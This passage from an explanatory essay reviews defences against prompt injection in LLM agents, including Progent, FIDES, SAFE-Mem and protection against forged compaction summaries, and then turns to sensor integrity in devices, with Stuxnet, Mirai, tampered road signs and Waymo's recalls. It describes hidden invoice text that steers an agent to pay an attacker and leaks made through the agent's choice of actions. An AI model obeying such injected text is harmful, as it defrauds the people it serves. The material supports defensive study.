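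Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent without making the agent much less useful. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every proposed expansion of the rules in that test. The approval requirement therefore blocked nothing, and the low rate is mostly evidence that GPT-4o wrote sensible rules. The first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero, and only 6 per cent of the proposed changes needed approval.

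Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none on FIDES with them on. Adding the same checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but that agent usually completed far fewer tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Software | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
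|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These results are for GPT-4o, which often confused the names of hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41, so the loss in completed tasks is probably smaller with current models.

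Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defences. The ordinary agent gets credit for every task it finishes, as if a person had approved all its actions, while the defended agent fails whenever it would need to ask for approval. Real products do ask for approval, and GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, requires it for any tool call that does more than read. They therefore measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals per task. Basic label checks reduced the total number of approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own planner, Prudentia, plans around the calls that the policy will block, and it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

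### An attack designed for Progent

The attacks in AgentDojo are older than the defences, and earlier defences had also looked strong against fixed attacks. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack written for it. The hidden text presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorized, to try to get the model writing the rules to allow it.

| Software | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
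|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better overall than the standard one, but this is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that ignored every attack on the office tasks even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, the averages would be about 39, 6 and 4 per cent. The researchers tried only one handwritten attack template, and its gentler wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. They also work for a company that builds this kind of defence.

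With the protection, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45 to 27 per cent, and the agent made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The most important missing test is an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow.

### Labels for an agent's memories

An agent that saves notes can lose track of who said what. Suppose the unknown sender claims in the email to be a supplier approved by the hospital, and the assistant saves this in its memory.

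Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, give each stored claim a level that depends on its source. The levels run from description, the weakest, through attribute, preference and rule to permission. A claim from an outside document can serve only as a description, however the document words it. Li and colleagues cite Biba for the formula, in which a claim's usable level is the lower of two:

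usable level = min(what the claim asserts, what its source may establish)

The email claims that the hospital approved the sender, but information from its source can be used only as a description, not as permission. The assistant may therefore report the claim but may not rely on it to make a payment.

In tests with GPT-5.6-terra, SAFE-Mem cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's memory from 26.7 to 2.6 per cent. When users had asked the agent to remember something, it answered correctly 86.3 per cent of the time with SAFE-Mem and 75.9 per cent without a defence. A stricter system, TMA-NM, stopped about as many attacks but recalled only 9.6 per cent of what users had asked it to keep. SAFE-Mem still relies on a language model to judge what each claim asserts and what each request needs. When a document merely suggested something about the user, the agent still asserted it about half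 the time.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

Long conversations cause a similar problem. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent's software periodically replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,108 automatic compactions in the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. In every case the software inserted the summary as if the user had written it.

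This undermines systems such as Progent, which trust the user's messages. In one example, a user asks about spending in March, and a bank transaction contains a hidden instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment, but the summary then lists it as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as a new request and permits a transfer to the attacker's account.

Fei and colleagues changed Progent to write new rules for each request. The agent then completed 68 per cent of the later tasks in a session, compared with 12 per cent when the rules were fixed at the start.

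False data was harder to catch than false instructions. In another test, the user had told the agent which account to use for rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. After a compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Rules written by one model allowed payment to the attacker's account 91 per cent of the time, and rules written by another allowed it 59 per cent of the time. When the models wrote the rules from the user's own words, the rules never allowed it.

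A better summary would not solve the problem. Let *p*(real) be the chance that the software permits a payment to the account in a genuine notice, and *p*(forged) the chance for a forged one. Fei and colleagues proved that, for any system that sees only the text,

*p*(real) − *p*(forged) ≤ *d*

where *d* measures how well the two kinds of notice can be told apart, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If *d* is 0.1 and the system accepts 95 per cent of genuine notices, it must accept at least 85 per cent of forgeries.

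Their solution lets the agent read the summary but gives the rule-writing model only what the user typed. The software adds a cryptographic code to each of the user's messages on arrival and keeps the messages unchanged. Before the model writes new rules, the software checks that the messages are all genuine, complete and in order. If any check fails, the software blocks all of the agent's actions. The attacker achieved nothing in any of the 40 sessions attacked. This does not help if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account is on the invoice. The hospital would then have to verify who sent the invoice.

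### Who decides what to trust

Each of these systems relies on correct information about where data came from. An email from an unknown sender is easy to handle, but if a thief has taken over a known supplier's mailbox, a rule that marks email from known suppliers as trusted will also mark the thief's invoice as trusted. The clerk might also paste the invoice into the chat, where the system would treat it as the clerk's own words. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, as deployed, treats data as trusted if a programmer forgets to label it.

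Costa and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their tests by marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That is a fair way to test whether FIDES enforces its labels, but a hospital can't label its fields this way because it doesn't know where future attacks will appear.

Labels can also disappear when an agent saves a note in one session and reads it in another. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents a tool that reconstructs such links from an agent's logs. It scored 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES, where 1 means no missed links and no false alarms. The test probably understates how well FIDES works, because Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of link their tool looks for. They report that FIDES misses cases in which a malicious web page changes the agent's choice of tool. But Costa and colleagues describe FIDES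 as treating any call the agent makes after reading such a page as untrusted, so the policy should block it. The new tool works only after the event, so it could help the hospital trace a fraudulent payment but not prevent one.

### When everything needs approval

Biba's complaint about the low-water mark applies to agents too. After the assistant reads one stranger's email, every later payment in the same conversation needs approval, even a nurse's wages. Hiding untrusted text delays this, but some tasks, including many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Opening the file lowers the agent's level, so FIDES blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues say this is intended, but the user's bill still isn't paid.

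The hospital could start a fresh conversation for each task, much as Biba's programs had to restart. Otherwise the clerk will see many requests for approval, and people who approve honest invoices all day may stop reading them. In their figures, Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person approves every request in a legitimate task, and they do not test whether anyone would notice a fraudulent one. The hospital could let the assistant pay accounts on its supplier list automatically, up to a limit, and ask the clerk only about new accounts, which would give the clerk time to telephone the supplier.

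### Leaks through what the agent does

Labels follow data from one place to another, but an agent can reveal a secret without copying it anywhere. For example, hidden text in the invoice could contain an instruction to open one web page if the hospital's bank balance is above £1 million and another if it is not. The owner of the pages can then tell whether the balance is above £1 million from which page the assistant opens, even though the assistant never sends the figure.

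Each choice of this kind reveals one yes-or-no answer. Twenty-seven choices are enough to reveal an eight-digit account number, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million and the number has only 100 million possible values. An agent can also leak information by doing nothing. Shim and colleagues asked an agent to tidy a list that mixed real and invented private records, and the records it refused to delete were the real ones.

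Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not prevent such indirect leaks. To rule them out, it would have to stop an agent that has read anything secret from using any tool whose effects an outsider can see. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of them by causing an error at a chosen moment. The rule against untrusted influence still helps, because hidden text from an untrusted source cannot steer a planning model that never reads it.

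### Misleading text that triggers no forbidden action

The monitor checks actions, so it does not stop an assistant from writing something false. Hidden text in the invoice might lead the assistant to summarize it as "routine, matches our order", and no rule blocks this because writing a summary is not a payment. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text from Progent's scope, and CaMeL's developers exclude them too. Progent's scope also leaves out attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several acceptable ones.

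False text can also defeat the approval step. A clerk who relies on the assistant's summary may approve a payment that the monitor correctly blocked. The request for approval should therefore come from the monitor and show the actual account number and amount, next to the details the hospital already has on file for that supplier.

### Which meaning of integrity the rules enforce

These systems enforce something close to narrow integrity, extended from stored data to an agent's actions. Only authorized people and sources may determine what the agent does. This goes further than preventing unauthorized changes to files, because the monitor blocks payment of the unknown sender's invoice even though nobody altered it on its way to the hospital.

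The rules do not enforce broad integrity, because they do not check whether information is correct. A payment can go through even if a trusted supplier types £10,000 instead of £1,000, while the monitor blocks any invoice from an unknown supplier, including one that is right in every detail. Biba accepted this limit. He wrote that integrity means keeping to a standard and implies nothing about how good the standard is, and he assumed that somebody had already verified that the program worked properly.

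In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent took an action that was authorized but poorly justified. The user had asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw one large payment and changed the password without opening the hidden description that might have explained the payment. This broke no rule, because the agent had used only trusted data. Santos-Grueiro also treats the quality of the work as separate from authorization. In 400 programming sessions, no unauthorized action got past the system's checks, but only 231 sessions ended with the task safely completed.

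The hospital still needs Clark and Wilson's checks, including someone to count the vials, to verify that the invoice is correct. A monitor could require the count by blocking payment until a second employee has recorded the delivery, but it couldn't verify the number that employee entered.

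## Networked devices: false readings and wrong actions

A networked device has to use whatever reading its sensor gives, just as a monitor that relies on an employee to count vials has to use whatever number the employee enters. The device often acts on the reading immediately, without anyone checking it.

Consider a hospital's vaccine fridge. Its controller compares the sensor's reading with a target and runs the compressor until they match. If *x* is the real temperature, *e* the sensor's error and *r* the target, the controller makes *x* + *e* equal to *r*, so

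*x* = *r* − *e*

An error in a fridge's temperature sensor shifts the actual temperature by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the target is 5°C and the sensor reads 6 degrees too high, the fridge settles at −1°C, which is cold enough to ruin many vaccines. The display still shows 5°C, and an alarm that uses the same sensor does not go off.

If someone leaked the fridge's temperature log, the hospital would be embarrassed at most. A broken compressor could ruin the vaccines too, but the reading would rise and set off the alarm. For this fridge, integrity matters most because the hospital needs a true reading to notice any other fault.

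In 2016, before he dropped availability from his forecast, Schneier argued in two essays on Schneier on Security that, for connected devices, threats to integrity and availability are much worse than threats to confidentiality. For example, a hacker can do more harm to the owner of a smart door lock than an eavesdropper can. An eavesdropper on driverless cars learns where they are going, but someone who feeds them false information might make them crash.

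Confidentiality also matters in the lock example, since a burglar who learns that a house is empty can break in through a window. The car example is stronger evidence that integrity matters more, because knowing a car's route is not enough to make it crash.

Schneier also blamed the growing number of connections between devices. Among *n* devices there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and a weakness in one device of a pair may expose the other. His essay gave 12.5 million interactions for 1,000 systems, but a reader, Robert Fenichel, pointed out that the correct figure is about half a million. Even that figure is too high as a measure of the danger, because most pairs of devices never exchange anything.

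### Stuxnet, a Jeep and a botnet of cameras

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, combined false readings with altered commands. It was designed to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It took over the small industrial computers that ran the centrifuges. One version closed valves to raise the pressure while it showed operators a looped 21-second recording of normal readings. A later version sped up the rotors from about 1,060 turns per second to 1,410, and at other times slowed them almost to a stop.

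Iran replaced roughly 1,000 centrifuges around the time of the Stuxnet attack, though outsiders do not know how many of them the malware broke. The replayed readings hid the real pressure from operators, who could otherwise have shut the machines down.

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a motorway. They got in through the entertainment system and rewrote the software on a chip connected to the car's internal network. From there they could send commands to other parts of the car, which acted on them because messages on that network carried no proof of who had sent them. They disabled the accelerator in traffic and the brakes in a car park. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles as a result.

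Miller and Valasek could also track a car's location, so the same flaw threatened all three properties. Schneier's ranking fits this case well because the driver was in danger from losing control of the car, whether one calls that a loss of integrity or of availability.

The Mirai malware fits this pattern less well. In 2016 it spread to cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords, and at its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. The infected cameras kept filming, and most of their owners probably noticed nothing. That October, attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for hours.

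Mirai violated the devices' integrity in the narrow sense that it ran unauthorized software on them. But no camera gave a false reading or moved anything, and most victims did not own the devices. The attackers wanted the cameras because they were numerous, online and badly protected, not because they could sense their surroundings.

### How industrial guidance ranks the three properties

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, trains and power stations. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) advises that security for these systems typically puts integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, with safety "as an overarching priority". This is closer to what Schneier wrote in 2016 than to his later claim that integrity alone comes next.

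Availability ranks high because many industrial processes run continuously. An office worker can restart a frozen computer, but restarting a controller may halt production or leave a process uncontrolled. Operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, which delays security fixes.

Safety is separate from confidentiality, integrity and availability. An infusion pump can keep its data secret, obey only authorized staff and run without interruption, and still deliver a dangerous dose that a doctor prescribed by mistake. Security can also make a device less safe. If the pump locks itself after three wrong passwords, a nurse may be unable to stop it in an emergency. The guide states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

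Sometimes safety requires giving up availability. In 2017, intruders put malware called Triton on the controllers meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. The attack triggered a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down. The owner lost production, but nobody was hurt. The intruders could reprogram the controllers because staff had left a physical key in the programming position. NIST advises keeping such keys in the "Run" position except during programming.

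However, shutting down is not always safe, as with an aircraft in flight or a ventilator. For such cases, NIST recommends that systems degrade in stages, from full automation to closer human involvement and then to manual control.

Confidentiality comes last in this ranking but still matters. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other American and foreign agencies, warns that network diagrams and safety documents are highly valuable to attackers. Stuxnet's designers, for example, needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz to know which valves to close.

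### What a signature on a sensor reading proves

A sensor can sign its readings, just as a developer signs model weights. This would stop an intruder on the network from altering readings or inventing new ones.

Signing sensor readings would not necessarily stop a replay like Stuxnet's, because a recording of genuine readings includes their valid signatures. The sensor also has to sign the time or a running count with each reading, so that the receiver can reject old ones.

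Even then, a signature doesn't show that the sensor measured correctly. The fridge's faulty sensor would sign a reading of 5°C while the vaccines froze. An attacker could cause the same damage without the sensor's key by warming the sensor with a heat pack.

Altered road signs can cause the same problem in a car. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. An image-recognition model classified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85 per cent of the video frames they took from a moving car. The model did not control the car. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35-mile-an-hour sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85, and the car began to accelerate before the driver braked. A newer version of the camera system did not make this mistake.

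If the Tesla's camera had signed every picture, the signature would have been valid, because the picture came from the right camera and accurately showed a sign with tape on it. The error came later, when the model interpreted the picture. This is evasion, and a better model can resist it, as the newer camera system did.

If somebody put up a convincing forged sign with a limit of 85, the car would drive too fast even though its camera worked and its model read the sign correctly. The car would need other evidence, such as a map that lists the road's speed limit, rather than a better model. The *Spectrum* essay, also on Schneier on Security, recommends comparing several kinds of input as well as signing sensor data.

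### When three sensors vote

Engineers have long used spare sensors to catch errors. Suppose three sensors check whether the pressure in a hospital's oxygen supply is too low, each gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, and the controller follows the majority. If the errors are independent and *p* is the chance of each, the majority is wrong when exactly two sensors are wrong or all three are:

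3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* = 0.01 this is 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent. Voting has made a wrong answer roughly 34 times less likely.

As with agents that run the same model, the improvement depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one cause, such as a blocked pipe that feeds all three sensors, makes them all wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, and the rest of their errors are independent. Each sensor is still wrong 1 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is now wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often as when all the errors were independent.

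Comparing two sensors can reveal an error but not which reading is right. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the airflow, but its flight-control system used only one at a time. After two crashes that killed 346 people, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and leave the system off if they disagreed. Pilots then fly without it, which is safer than letting it act on a false reading.

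An attacker will deliberately look for one change that fools several sensors at once. Three identical cameras would all see the same tape on a sign, so a majority vote among them would be no better than one camera's reading. Different kinds of sensor are harder to fool together, because tape that changes how a sign looks does not change the distance a radar measures. But radar cannot read a speed limit and is little help in understanding a police officer's hand signals, so the camera is the car's only source for some of the information it needs.

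### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars carry cameras, radar and laser sensors, but they still made mistakes in 2026 that led to four safety recalls.

| Recall | What the cars could do wrong | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|
| May | Slow down for a flooded lane without stopping | The action, since the car had detected the flood |
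| June | Drive at speed through freeway construction zones | The reading, the action or both |
| November | Enter closed freeway lanes | Not specified |
| November | Fail to stay stopped for police hand signals | Not specified |

The May case shows that correct data is not enough to prevent a wrong action. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but on faster roads it might keep going anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the construction-zone failures to software that sometimes failed to recognize the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

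Thirteen incidents preceded the June recall. Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving and began installing new software on 16 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

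California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November after three of the company's cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that nobody had crashed or been hurt at the construction site. It also restricted freeway driving in other states. Its November recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

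Yet Waymo's cars appear to injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The company calculates that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the same reduction at 82%. The two figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

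These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend on an estimate of how people would have driven on the same roads. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also favoured Waymo, but by less. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data is much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

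If Waymo's estimate is right, autonomous cars do not need perfect integrity to be worth having. Had a regulator kept them off the road until they never misread a cone, people would have driven those 271 million miles instead and had several hundred more injury crashes. Human drivers also misread signs, and road safety has always depended on keeping errors rare and survivable.

But the average doesn't show that software errors, unlike human ones, can occur across a whole fleet at once. Seven Waymo cars misunderstood a row of cones on the same day because they shared the same software. Three sensors with a common fault have the same problem on a smaller scale. An attacker who found a sticker that fooled one car could use it against thousands, and a record of ordinary driving is poor evidence of how the cars would respond to it.

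The record is also too short to show how often rare disasters happen. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so one serious software fault could completely change the comparison.

Managing errors therefore requires someone to notice a shared fault quickly and limit where the cars can go until the company has fixed it. Waymo did this in the spring, but its fix did not last, and in November the state banned the cars from freeways, where the failures had occurred, while allowing them to keep running on city streets. That seems reasonable for a fleet that is safer than average overall but unreliable on freeways.

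### Rules for connected devices

California officials can now close an area to driverless cars at short notice because of a public safety problem. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, driverless cars in the area must leave and no others may enter. A company that disobeys may lose its permit. The order is therefore an input that needs protection, since a forged one could clear every driverless taxi from a district.

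Other rules aim to protect devices from attackers. Since April 2024, Britain has banned consumer devices that share an easily guessed default password, the weakness Mirai exploited. Manufacturers must also publish how long they will supply security updates.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, new products must protect the integrity of their data, commands and programs and keep their essential functions available. They must also limit the harm they do to other people's services, such as the denial-of-service attacks launched from devices infected with Mirai. Cars fall under separate rules, which require manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's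 life.

Schneier argued in 2016 that the market could not solve these problems, because buyers cannot judge a device's security and manufacturers have reasons to hide its flaws. Dave Sill, a reader, replied that private laboratories already test and certify electrical goods and could do the same for connected ones. But a certificate covers a device only as it was when tested, and manufacturers can lose interest in devices that are still in use. The European law generally requires at least five years of security updates, while NIST puts the typical life of industrial equipment at 10 to 15 years.

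None of these security rules would have kept Waymo's cars out of the construction zones, because nobody attacked the cars. Those failures were handled under ordinary vehicle-safety law, without anyone needing to decide whether they were failures of integrity.

### AI in industrial control

No comparable law governs how factories or water companies use AI in their controls. CISA's voluntary guidance advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems, partly because they can hallucinate. Companies more often use simpler predictive models near the machinery, for example to estimate when a generator will fail, and keep language models in their business systems.

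CISA recommends limiting how far AI can control equipment without a person involved. It also advises sending data out of the industrial network for the AI to analyse, so that an intruder who takes over the AI has no permanent route back to the equipment. Staff should be able to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or the sound and feel of the machine. If the output falls outside safe limits, the system should return to conventional automation or manual control.

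Human checks become less useful if the AI raises too many false alarms. Suppose a plant takes 10,000 readings a day and one of them indicates real danger. A model that flags 99 per cent of dangerous readings and only 1 per cent of normal ones would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. CISA therefore asks operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because a model can be 99 per cent accurate even when most of its alarms are false.

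Manual control also depends on people who can still do the work, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment without it. A plant that wants a human fallback has to let its operators practise running the equipment by hand sometimes, even when the AI is working properly. NIST began revising its industrial guide in January 2026, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded advice on AI.
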